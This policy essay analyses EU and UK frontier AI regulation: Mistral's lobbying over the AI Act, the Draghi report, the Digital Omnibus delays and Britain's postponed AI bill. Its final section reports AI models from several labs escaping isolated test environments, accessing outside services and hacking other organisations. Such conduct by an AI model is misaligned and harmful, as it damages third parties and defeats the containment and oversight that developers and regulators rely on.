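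Critics felt misled because Mistral had asked for lighter rules so that Europe would have an alternative to American companies, and now it was relying on one of them, Microsoft, for computing power and access to customers. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the deal was already in preparation during the negotiations. He reported that people involved in the talks had noticed Microsoft, Google and others lobbying less towards the end, since Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft, and the Commission said it would look into the partnership under competition law.

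Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules, so the overlap in time doesn't prove that it lobbied on Microsoft's behalf. Microsoft's stake was also small. VentureBeat's *The EU AI Act passed but Mistral parties on* reported that Mistral was worth about $2 billion after a $415 million round in December 2023, which included the American investors Andreessen Horowitz, Lightspeed, Nvidia and Salesforce. Microsoft's €15 million was less than 1% of that valuation. Microsoft's servers mattered more to Mistral than the investment did, and American funds had been backing the company since its first round.

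Mensch has responded to doubts about Mistral's independence by defining independence modestly. He told the Assemblée nationale that Europe obviously can't compete in AI without depending on outside suppliers, but that it can strengthen its position towards them. He said that venture funds owned less than 30% of Mistral, and that he would gladly have taken European ones had there been any. He refuses offers to buy the company and plans to list it on a stock exchange. By 2026 Mistral was training its new models in France, on what he called the country's largest computing cluster. This reasonably describes a company trying to become less dependent, but it is a weaker promise than the sovereignty invoked in the 2023 open letter.

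### From opposition to the Code of Practice

Both companies accepted the final Act. Mensch called it "perfectly manageable for us" in *Le Monde*, and Andrulis said the current version was "fine" after improvements "on the finish line".

In 2024 Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build large models and turned to software that helps companies and public bodies run AI. By January 2025 well-financed start-ups in Germany and Britain had "sputtered or stopped making major models", as Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* put it, and Mistral was the only plausible European competitor left. The AI Act's duties for models did not apply until August 2025, so complying with them cannot have caused Aleph Alpha's change of course, though the prospect of them may have discouraged investors.

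By March 2025, Mensch was relaxed about the Act. He called it premature and too focused on technology, but "in a workable state" and not Europe's biggest problem, according to Bertuzzi (2025). He worried more about fragmented markets and whether European companies were ambitious enough in adopting AI.

Four months later, in July 2025, he joined more than forty other European chief executives, including those of Airbus and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, in asking the Commission for a two-year pause. Their letter covered the duties for general-purpose models, due in August 2025, and those for high-risk uses, due in August 2026. Mistral signed the Code of Practice the same month. The Commission refused the pause, and the model duties took effect on time, but the EU postponed the high-risk duties in 2026.

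Mistral could ask for a pause and sign the Code without contradiction, since the Act bound it either way. It is harder to explain why a company that found the Act manageable needed two more years. The best explanation is uncertainty, since the Code appeared only weeks before the duties began. In *European AI*, a policy paper that draws on figures from December 2025, Mistral AI asks the EU to apply new rules only once their standards and guidelines are available.

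In the same paper, Mistral does not ask for the model rules to be abolished. It wants clearer documentation requirements, clearly defined thresholds for systemic risk, and the option for model developers to test their products under a regulator's supervision. It also proposes new duties. AI providers with annual revenue above €500 million would have to publish environmental assessments to qualify for public contracts, and would add them to the technical documentation that the Act already requires. Companies that train models in the EU with more than a set amount of computation would have to use certified European infrastructure, above all for public-sector and critical uses. Mistral would probably gain from this last rule, and proposing it is hard to reconcile with Mensch's statement to the inquiry in May 2026 that regulating to defend European companies doesn't work.

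O's 2023 warning was about Parliament's draft, so signing the Code doesn't contradict it. The final Act requires much less of most developers, so Mistral's success under it doesn't prove him wrong about the draft. It does show that rules for models need not be fatal. In September 2025, a month after the duties began, Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025).

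Mensch and O now make the claim on behalf of other companies. Mensch said in 2026 that Mistral can afford a compliance team of five, but that a new founder will be frightened and may leave for the United States. O agreed that the model rules were no problem for Mistral and asked whether anyone could have founded it after the Act. Cyrielle Chatelain, the member of parliament questioning him, replied that people start AI companies in France every day. O had given an example earlier in the hearing, when he said that the computer scientist Yann LeCun had just raised €1 billion in a few weeks for a new venture, on what O called a simple idea. But LeCun is one of the most famous researchers in the field, and investors may be less patient with an unknown founder who has legal costs.

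## The Draghi report and the argument from productivity

In September 2023, while the AI Act was still under negotiation, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen asked Mario Draghi to report on Europe's competitiveness. Draghi had led the European Central Bank and later the Italian government. His report, the European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), appeared in September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force. It covers the whole economy, from energy to defence, and devotes only a few sentences to the AI Act, but opponents of EU technology rules have often cited them since.

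### A gap that lies mostly in technology

The Draghi report starts from the EU's slow growth. At 2015 prices, the gap in output between the EU and the United States widened from just over 15% in 2002 to 30% in 2023. Faster population growth in the United States accounts for part of that increase. Per person, and adjusted for differences in prices, the gap grew only from 31% to 34%, and lower productivity explains about 70% of the gap. European labour productivity climbed from 22% of the American level in 1945 to 95% in 1995, but has since fallen below 80%.

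Draghi blamed this reversal mainly on Europe's failure to profit from the internet, either by founding technology companies or by using digital technology in other industries. As evidence, he compared productivity growth outside the main information and communication technology (ICT) sectors. Between 2000 and 2019, it was 0.8% a year in the United States and 0.6% in the ten EU countries with suitable data. With all 27 member states included, the difference is close to zero, and from 2013 to 2019 the EU was ahead.

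These figures support Draghi's point about Europe's shortage of technology companies better than his point about slow adoption of technology elsewhere. If European businesses outside ICT kept pace with American ones, the shortage was Europe's main weakness and slow adoption mattered less. Draghi answered that the calculation may understate the effect of ICT, because American banks and professional firms also became much more productive by using it.

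The evidence of slow adoption is more direct for AI. According to the detailed analysis that the European Commission published with the main report, only 11% of EU companies had adopted AI, against a target of 75% for 2030. The main report adds that 30% of large businesses used it in 2023, but only 7% of small and medium-sized ones did. Progress on deeper adoption had "stayed pretty flat" by March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). But Draghi conceded that estimates of AI's effect on productivity across the economy were still uncertain.

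### Capital, markets, energy and skills

Regulation is one of several causes in the report, and a lack of investment is another. Investors put about $8 billion of venture capital into AI in the EU in 2023, compared with $68 billion in the United States and $15 billion in China. Draghi attributed this gap partly to a shortage of European investors and partly to companies seeking less money in Europe, because a market divided by national rules gives them less room to grow. Of the 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

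Divided markets also slow the adoption of AI. A company has to pay for data, staff and reorganisation before it gains anything from AI, and a large company can spread that cost over more sales. European companies that struggle to expand across borders stay small, so fewer of them can justify the expense.

Europe's high energy prices and skills shortages have little to do with technology law. European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, which makes data centres more expensive to run. The EU produces about 850 graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics per million inhabitants each year, while the United States produces more than 1,100, and many of Europe's best graduates then leave. In surveys that Draghi cited, more than 60% of EU companies called regulation an obstacle to investment, around 60% said the same of energy prices, and almost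 60% of a lack of skills. Because the surveys only count complaints, they can't show which obstacle reduces investment most, but they give no reason to rank regulation far above the other two.

Draghi's main remedy was for the EU to raise annual investment by about five percentage points of GDP, to levels last seen in the 1960s and 1970s. Others have also read the report broadly. In *Charting a European path to competitiveness* (2026), CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, calls for reforms to risk capital, the single market, energy prices and research. In *Europe's competitiveness*, the German industry federation BDI complains of bureaucracy, but also of high energy prices, low research spending and dependence on imported raw materials.

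### What Draghi wrote about the AI Act and the GDPR

Much of Draghi's criticism of digital regulation concerns differences between countries. He counted around 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, or about ten regulators for each member state. He objected to governments that add their own requirements to EU law, and to the uneven enforcement of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The EU could meet these objections by applying one set of rules in the same way everywhere, without weakening them.

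Draghi also criticised laws that dictate business practices in advance to prevent possible harm. His example was the AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models, whose computing threshold "some state-of-the-art models already exceed". This is an odd complaint, because legislators set the threshold to catch such models. Draghi did not estimate what the duties cost or explain how they would hold back a company that only uses AI. He acknowledged that the EU has no quantitative framework for weighing the costs and benefits of new laws. Bruegel traces the preference for precaution to the EU Treaty, which predates the AI Act.

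Draghi was more careful in the detailed volume. He called the ambitions of the GDPR and the AI Act "commendable", but warned that overlaps and inconsistencies between the two laws could shut European companies out of early AI innovations. He saw an "unavoidable trade-off" between stronger upfront safeguards and lighter rules that encourage investment, and wanted to lighten the rules "without lowering consumer standards". He was sharper in public, and ANSA (2024) reported that month that he had saved his most pointed criticism for the two laws, calling them "this legislation that we have given ourselves".

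### Adoption instead of champions

Draghi's argument differs from the one France and Germany had made for Mistral and Aleph Alpha. He rejected defending national champions because doing so can stifle competition and innovation, and he wanted governments to support sectors rather than companies. He also recommended low trade barriers with the United States in digital goods and services so that Europe would keep its access to the latest AI models and processors, a policy unlikely to appeal to a government whose main aim was to shelter Mistral. Draghi did regret that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had to look for money overseas, but he expected most of the gains to come from carmakers, hospitals and drug companies that use AI, regardless of who trained the model.

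*Competitiveness the European Way* (2026), from the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, also argues that AI affects the economy mainly by spreading across firms and sectors, and only secondarily through frontier breakthroughs.

If adoption matters most, the AI Act's high-risk rules deserve more attention than its rules for frontier models. The high-risk rules also cover AI in products such as medical devices, so a manufacturer that adds AI to its surgical robots may have to meet them itself. If the cost is too high, it will sell the robots later, at a higher price or not at all, and hospitals will have less AI to adopt.

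The developers of systemic-risk models, by contrast, can spread the cost of their duties over customers worldwide, and the surgical-robot maker's share would be negligible. The maker would be affected more if a developer kept a new model out of Europe to avoid the rules. That risk is the best productivity argument against frontier duties. Draghi touched on it when he warned that European companies might miss early innovations, but he blamed uncertainty and overlapping laws in general and gave no example of a model withheld because of its developer's safety duties.

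His proposals for AI also lean towards adoption. They include:

- a plan to develop specialised AI for ten industries, among them cars, energy, defence and healthcare, using data that companies would share under protection from competition law;
- harmonised "sandboxes", schemes in which companies can try out AI under a regulator's supervision;
- a quick review of the main AI rules at regular intervals, for example every three years;
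- simpler rules, especially for small companies, and the removal of overlaps between the GDPR and the AI Act;
- more capacity for AI on Europe's public supercomputers, which small companies could use free of charge in return for shares, royalties or dividends.

None of these proposals would have repealed the duties for frontier models or postponed the AI Act.

### The call for a pause

Draghi went further on 16 September 2025, at a Brussels conference on the progress of his recommendations. He called the AI Act "a source of uncertainty" and asked for a pause while the EU assessed possible drawbacks, as Kroet and Genovese (2025) reported. The pause was to cover the rules for high-risk systems. According to Markeviciute (2025), in *Five takeaways for tech from Draghi's speech*, he did not criticise the codes of practice. The model rules had been his example of excessive regulation in 2024,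 but he left them alone in this speech, six weeks after they took effect.

Draghi asked for less than the European chief executives had in their July letter, which also covered the model rules. He was more radical on privacy, calling for a drastic simplification of the GDPR, which he said raises the cost of data by about 20%.

Besides discussing rules in the speech, Draghi criticised the EU's slow progress and its lack of a clear plan to fund essential investment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU falls behind on growth a year after Draghi report* (2025).

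### From the report to the Digital Omnibus on AI

According to the European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness* web page, many of Draghi's recommendations went into von der Leyen's political guidelines and her instructions to individual commissioners. In January 2025 the Commission followed with the Competitiveness Compass, a programme based on his analysis. The European Commission's *One year after Draghi report* (2025) calls the Compass the new Commission's first act and describes Draghi as a special adviser to von der Leyen.

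Draghi's influence on the simplification of digital law is real but easy to overstate. The Commission had announced a 25% cut in companies' reporting obligations before his report came out, although PYMNTS's *Draghi Calls for Pause on Implementing EU’s AI Act* (2025) credits him with having "touched off" the EU's drive to untangle its rules. Draghi asked the Commission to make that cut in full and to aim for up to 50% for small and medium-sized companies. Talks on delaying parts of the AI Act were also under way before his speech in September 2025, though Bertuzzi's *Draghi calls for pausing EU AI Act, ‘radical simplification’ of GDPR* (2025) judges that he added weight to them.

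The result for AI was the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. It changed the timetable as follows:

| Rules | Earlier date | Date under the Omnibus |
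|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as AI for recruitment or credit assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| New bans, on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
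| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | No delay |
| Commission's power to enforce the model duties | 2 August 2026 | No delay |

The Omnibus also appears to have left the substance of model providers' duties unchanged. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes it as a change for the developers and users of AI systems, meaning applications rather than models. Many frontier developers also sell applications, so the Omnibus does affect them in that role. For example, a company with a chatbot already on the market gained four months to comply with the rule on marking AI-generated content.

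Frontier developers also face a stronger supervisor. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that when one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the AI Office alone now oversees that system. OpenAI therefore answers to the AI Office for ChatGPT as well as for the model behind it. The Omnibus also widened the Office's enforcement powers.

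### Too much deregulation or too little

Others have used Draghi's report to support arguments that go further than his. *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), published by EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, cites his count of laws and regulators and concludes that this patchwork explains the main problems of Europe's technology sector. It also uses the 40 start-ups that moved abroad as evidence against regulation. Draghi gave the same figure to show what happens when companies can't easily grow across a divided market. He saw regulation as part of that problem, but he gave at least as much weight to finance and the structure of European industry.

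The charge that the EU has used Draghi's name for more deregulation than he proposed is harder to prove against the Omnibus. Draghi himself asked for the pause in 2025, and the Omnibus delayed roughly what he wanted delayed. For frontier models it did less than his report could have justified, since it kept the threshold he had criticised. The charge does have some support. The 2024 report asked for simpler and more consistent rules, and a delay makes them neither. The EU also acted on the rules before it had a plan for the investment that Draghi considered essential. Postponing a duty costs governments far less than raising investment by 5% of GDP, so they are tempted to follow only his advice on rules.

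Businesses that wanted more relief also have a reasonable case. The chief executives had asked for a two-year delay to both sets of rules. The Omnibus delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by sixteen months and those for AI in products by twelve, but it did not delay the duties for models. National Law Review (2026) warned companies not to mistake the law for "a broad pause on AI regulation in Europe". The Omnibus also left out the drastic simplification of the GDPR that Draghi had called for, although it does make it easier to process personal data to detect bias.

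The EU published the law granting the delay in its Official Journal only on 24 July 2026. A careful company had to keep preparing for the August deadline until then, and may have spent much of the money that the delay was supposed to save.

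## Britain's postponed frontier AI law and the argument from investment

Worries about competitiveness delayed parts of an existing law in the EU, while Britain has postponed a law that ministers have yet to publish. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models before it won the July 2024 election, but by early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill. Ministers have given several reasons for the delay, though the public has learned of the fear of putting off AI companies mainly from an unnamed source.

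### From Sunak's refusal to Labour's promise

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister until that election, said at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023 that Britain's answer to the risks of AI was "not to rush to regulate". This was a few weeks before France, Germany and Italy circulated their joint paper. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he explained that he wanted to encourage innovation rather than stifle it, and that he doubted anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

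He warned that AI could make chemical or biological weapons easier to build and that, in the most unlikely and extreme case, humanity could lose control of it. Only the developers were testing their models, and he did not want them "marking their own homework", so he announced an AI Safety Institute to examine new models for everything from bias and misinformation to the most serious risks. Companies had already given Britain privileged access to their models.

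Sunak's argument that too little was known to legislate was bound to weaken, because the institute existed to supply the missing knowledge, but his preference for innovation could outlast that gap. He also thought leadership in safe AI would bring jobs and investment to the UK, where he said all the leading AI companies had put their European headquarters. He did not explain why companies would welcome testing by the state but resent a legal duty to undergo it.

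In February 2024, five months before he became technology secretary, Peter Kyle said that a Labour government would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their test data, according to *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, by the law firm Bird & Bird. *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*, by another law firm, Osborne Clarke, described the plan as writing the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law.

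The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto, *Change*, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It also promised a partnership with business to deliver growth, and a new office to help regulators approve products faster. These aims were compatible in principle, since rules for a handful of companies would apply to almost no British businesses.

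The first King's Speech under Keir Starmer, on 17 July 2024, was vaguer. The government writes this speech to announce its bills for the coming session of Parliament. In *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), it promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those developing the most powerful AI models. The text names a bill after the promise on employment rights, but not after the one on AI. Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) reported that the programme included more than 35 bills but stopped short of proposing a specific AI law. Bird & Bird found no further detail in the notes published with the speech. Kyle nevertheless said on 26 July that the government remained committed to AI legislation, according to PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025).

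### The short bill and the events of February 2025

Ministers planned to have a short bill ready within months of taking office. TechMarketView (2025), a technology analyst firm, said it concerned large language models such as the one behind ChatGPT. Developers would have had to submit these models to the institute for testing.

This was much less than the EU requires of developers of systemic-risk models. The bill would have changed little for companies that already cooperated with the institute, and would have mattered most for any that refused access or offered it too late for the results to be useful. A duty to submit a model would not have let the institute stop its release.

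Donald Trump won the American presidential election in November 2024, and the bill did not appear. In February 2025, Britain declined to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris, where US Vice President JD Vance had criticised "excessive" regulation. Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) presented the refusal as a move towards the American position. Britain and the United States had both signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI while Joe Biden was president, so closeness to Washington had not always meant avoiding international rules.

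The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) the same month. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer with his own AI bill, called the change "not helpful" in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026). Sunak had wanted the institute to study bias and misinformation as well as catastrophic risks, and the new name suggested a narrower concern with national security. The case for testing frontier models remained just as strong, since biological weapons and cyberattacks are security risks. The new name probably made the institute easier to defend to an American administration hostile to regulation.

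The Guardian's *UK Delays Plans to Regulate AI* (24 February 2025) reported that ministers had delayed the bill while they sought alignment with the Trump administration. A Labour source told the newspaper that the government was reluctant to do anything that might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. This is the most direct evidence that concern about competitiveness held up the bill, but it comes from an anonymous source.

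RPC's *UK AI regulation* reports that the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 called for regulators to spend less effort on enforcement and more on promoting AI in their sectors. The plan also included "AI Growth Zones" for new infrastructure and a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity. Because the government was trying to attract data centre builders, it had good reason to avoid a dispute with the companies that would use the data centres.

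### A wider bill that did not appear either

In June 2025 Kyle dropped the short bill and promised a "comprehensive" one, covering copyright as well as safety, for the next session of Parliament. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* attributed the plan to Kyle himself and cited unnamed sources who expected that the session might not open until May 2026, which would mean a delay of about a year.

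At the time, a dispute over copyright was holding up the government's Data Bill. Members of the House of Lords wanted the bill to settle how AI developers may use other people's work for training. On 11 June they gave way in return for a government report, with an interim version due within six months, according to Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025). Kyle's wider bill gave them another chance to legislate and let ministers put off the question.

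Liz Kendall succeeded Kyle in September 2025. On 19 January 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, answered a parliamentary question without making any commitment, writing that the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). In March, two months before the next King's Speech, the government published its copyright report and abandoned one possible settlement of the copyright dispute. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reported that the government had dropped the idea of a broad exception letting developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out.

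The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* found the omission conspicuous because Labour had repeatedly committed to some form of AI legislation. The accompanying notes announced a Regulating for Growth Bill, with powers to set up sandboxes of the kind Draghi had recommended for AI.

### The position under Andy Burnham

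Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in the summer of 2026. AI was still a peripheral subject for him in July, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026). But he gave Narayan a seat in his Cabinet, as PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* noted.

Pressure for a law grew in the autumn, after reports that AI agents from American laboratories had carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. At Labour's party conference, Burnham responded by promising to put AI "centre stage" when Britain chaired the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and to work on a global code, while Narayan was unwilling to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

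In October the government announced measures on AI risks, including possible changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies how AI affects society, objected that the measures put no duty on developers.

The terms of that bill support the objection. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), it tightens cyber security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. It also extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A developer with its own data centre might fall under these rules, but only as a data centre operator, regardless of what its models could do. The amendment the government announced on 30 November commits it to reviewing whether the rules should also cover government services.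 All these duties fall on the likely victims of an attack. They are worth having because attackers can use models from anywhere, but they do not replace testing the models.

Burnham used much stronger language that day before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He told them that AI was at a "tipping point" and might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. At his request, AISI published its advice to him as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), the institute believed, but was not certain, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

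He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget had also set aside £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. His main proposal was an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", with four aims:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
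- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third aims resemble duties that the EU already imposes on developers of systemic-risk models. But Burnham only asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The Prime Minister's Office did not mention a frontier AI bill in its announcement, and Barker did not report one two days later.

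An international agreement would ease worries about competitiveness, because rival countries would accept the same rules, but reaching one would be slow and uncertain. International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the G20 leaders will not meet in Manchester until 27 and 28 November 2027. That is more than three years after the King's Speech that first promised a law. Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. An agreement between governments would also not bind OpenAI or Google by itself, so Britain would probably still need a law to enforce it.

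### Reasons on and off the record

Ministers have given different reasons at different times for not having a frontier AI law. Of these, only the two Labour-era reasons most closely tied to competitiveness rest on anonymous reporting.

| Reason | Who gave it, and when | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Government should encourage innovation and does not yet understand AI well enough to legislate | Sunak, October 2023 | On the record |
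| A law could make Britain less attractive to AI companies | A Labour source, February 2025 | Unnamed source |
| Britain should align itself with the Trump administration | The Guardian, February 2025 | Press report, not a minister's public statement |
| Safety and copyright belong in one bill | Kyle, June 2025 | On the record |
| Regulators should govern most AI where people use it, with AISI studying frontier risks | Narayan, January 2026 | On the record |
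| Copyright law and a lack of infrastructure already prevent the development of frontier models in Britain | Narayan, autumn 2026 | On the record |

### Whether a testing law would put off investors

The strength of the investment argument depends on whom the law would cover. The 2024 King's Speech referred to those "working to develop" powerful models. If the duty applied only to development in Britain, it would cover Google DeepMind's London laboratory but not a laboratory in California. Google could then avoid the duty by moving the work, and Britain would be right to worry about losing investment. If the duty applied to any powerful model on sale in Britain, as the AI Act's duties do in the EU, Google could not avoid it by moving the laboratory.

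Companies could still respond by opening fewer offices and data centres in Britain, or by releasing their models there later. The short bill gave them little reason to do either, since AISI was already testing frontier models with their consent. They would have had more reason to fear later measures such as a licensing system or a power to block releases. Ministers could have reduced that fear by explicitly limiting the bill to testing.

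Sunak's opposite claim, that safety attracts investment, has some support. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, credits AISI with creating a British industry of more than 12,500 people who test and audit AI. AISI may deserve less credit than that, since it was founded only in 2023. But if such an industry can grow while testing is voluntary, a legal duty to test might well bring it more customers.

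Some developers have also begun to call for legislation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed principles for AI laws in November 2026 that included testing, audits and independent evaluators, according to International Business Times UK. Anthropic is unlikely to abandon Britain over a milder version of what its chief executive proposed, though it might prefer one American law to a different law in each country. Ministers can't infer from his view how Google or Meta would react.

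### Testing by consent

Governments of both parties have relied on voluntary testing since 2023. Narayan told MPs on 10 December 2025 that AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models and worked with laboratories to make their products safer, in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025). According to Associated Press, the institute's American counterpart has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's.

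Because AISI relies on developers' consent, it can change its tests as quickly as the models change, without waiting for Parliament. A developer that trusts the testers may also show them more than a law would require, while one facing legal penalties may let its lawyers decide what to disclose. The Carnegie Endowment regards AISI's privileged access as an asset for both national security and growth, and a badly written law could damage it.

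But the number of models tested is weak evidence that a law is unnecessary. It does not show whether any developer refused testing, how much time AISI had before a release, or how often a developer changed a model because of the results. AISI's access also depends on the goodwill of mostly American companies. Sunak founded the institute because he did not think the public should have to rely on developers to judge themselves, yet under a voluntary system developers still decide whether anyone else may test their models.

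Most frontier companies have already accepted voluntary safety principles agreed in Seoul. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, proposes using them as the basis for compulsory testing before release. Because such a law would mostly require what companies have already promised, it would answer part of the worry about cost and be harder for them to oppose.

Ministers also defend the present system by saying that regulators who know their own sectors should govern AI at the point of use. Narayan wrote that this was right for "the vast majority of AI systems", which leaves room for exceptions. In the December debate he told MPs about one, a new offence covering AI models optimised for child sexual abuse. The offence applies to the model itself. The government therefore accepts that some models are dangerous enough to regulate directly, but it has not yet explained why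 the most capable ones are not among them.

### The claim that copyright law is already a ban

Narayan went further at the 2026 party conference, claiming that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass human control, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it. He added that copyright law made it "illegal to develop a frontier large language model" in Britain.

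John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was "overstating the position under English law", according to Breese. A developer may legally train a model in Britain on its own material or on material it has licensed, though licences for so much text would be difficult and expensive to obtain. If it uses other people's work without permission, the owners can sue it, but it is unlikely to have committed a crime.

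Copyright law also does little about models trained abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of an image generator, in the British courts, but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The short bill mattered mainly for models like ChatGPT's, which an American company develops and British people use. Copyright law does not require anyone to test those models for dangerous abilities.

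The infrastructure obstacle Narayan described would shrink if the government got the extra data centres and much greater public computing capacity it wants. His argument is also hard to combine with the one about investment, because a law cannot drive frontier training out of Britain if nobody can train a frontier model there anyway. Britain could still lose research staff, offices, and data centres that run models for customers, but ministers would have to argue that separately.

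### What best explains the delay

Competitiveness and alignment with Washington are the most convincing explanations for why the short bill was shelved. Ministers had a manifesto promise and a limited plan, but they held back after Trump's victory. The evidence is one newspaper's anonymous source and the order of events, which do not prove the link. But the refusal to sign in Paris and the Action Plan's emphasis on promoting AI fit this explanation. Centre Think Tank also blamed caution about Washington, as well as the stand-off over copyright.

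The copyright dispute cannot explain the first delay, because the short bill did not deal with copyright. The dispute became an obstacle in June 2025, when Kyle decided to put copyright and model testing in one bill. A testing duty then had to wait until developers and the owners of creative work reached a settlement. Ministers could have separated the two subjects again, since AISI can test a model for dangerous abilities whoever owns its training data. The dispute therefore explains the wider bill's delay much better than it explains why ministers did not return to the short bill.

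Lack of time explains less of the delay. Private members' bills, such as Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill against superintelligent AI, rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* points out. But a government has much more control over what Parliament debates. Starmer's government found room for more than 35 bills in 2024 and for the Regulating for Growth Bill in 2026. Kyle also chose to replace a short bill with a longer one, which would have taken more time. If time ran out for AI legislation, that was mostly because ministers gave other bills priority.

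Changes of minister probably lengthened the later delay. Kyle had argued for a testing law while in opposition, and the bill lost its original sponsor when he left in September 2025. But both postponements happened while he was technology secretary. Burnham became prime minister after the King's Speech of May 2026, so he inherited a legislative programme without an AI bill. Narayan has spoken for the government on AI under both Burnham and his predecessor.

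It is harder to explain Burnham's own position as a wish to please Washington, since he has openly called for guardrails that Trump rejects. He may think that Britain would lose investment if it legislated alone, and so prefer to wait for the G20. He may also believe that only an international agreement can restrain companies that train their models elsewhere. The second reason would justify seeking an agreement, but Britain could still require tests of the models sold there in the meantime.

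## The case for binding rules in countries without a leading developer

Supporters of binding rules think that a country without a leading developer has more reason to regulate frontier models than a country with one. It cannot influence these models through the developer's owners, engineers or investors, so most of its influence comes from the conditions it sets for selling them. The rules protect its own people and businesses, and mainly foreign companies bear the cost. On this view, a government that gives up rules for competitiveness accepts the risks of foreign products to protect a very small domestic industry.

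Supporters of binding rules want different things. The Future of Life Institute has pressed for duties on general-purpose models since 2021. Two other non-profits, SaferAI and The Future Society, want the EU to enforce the duties it already has. Small-business associations want information from their suppliers, and the British campaign group ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence. Some supporters also deny that countries must choose between rules and growth. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argues that Britain can't safely use AI to grow unless it regulates the most advanced systems.

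### Harm from models built elsewhere

A model trained in California can harm people in Leeds or Lyon, whether or not their governments helped develop it. Supporters of binding rules take their main evidence from the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged the models had also accessed four other services. Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations, and one of Meta's models hacked another company.

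All of these models were being tested, so a duty to test would not by itself have prevented the break-ins. More compulsory testing could even cause more such accidents unless developers isolate their tests better. Mondaq (2026), a publisher of legal commentary, explains that Anthropic's models reached the internet because of a misunderstanding between the company and its evaluation partner. An outside audit might have caught that mistake, so the incidents support rules on containment better than rules on testing.

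The AI Act didn't prevent the incidents either. Its safety duties had applied for eleven months when the Hugging Face attack happened, although the Commission couldn't yet issue fines. Supporters can blame the lack of enforcement and opponents can blame the law itself, but the incidents don't show who is right.

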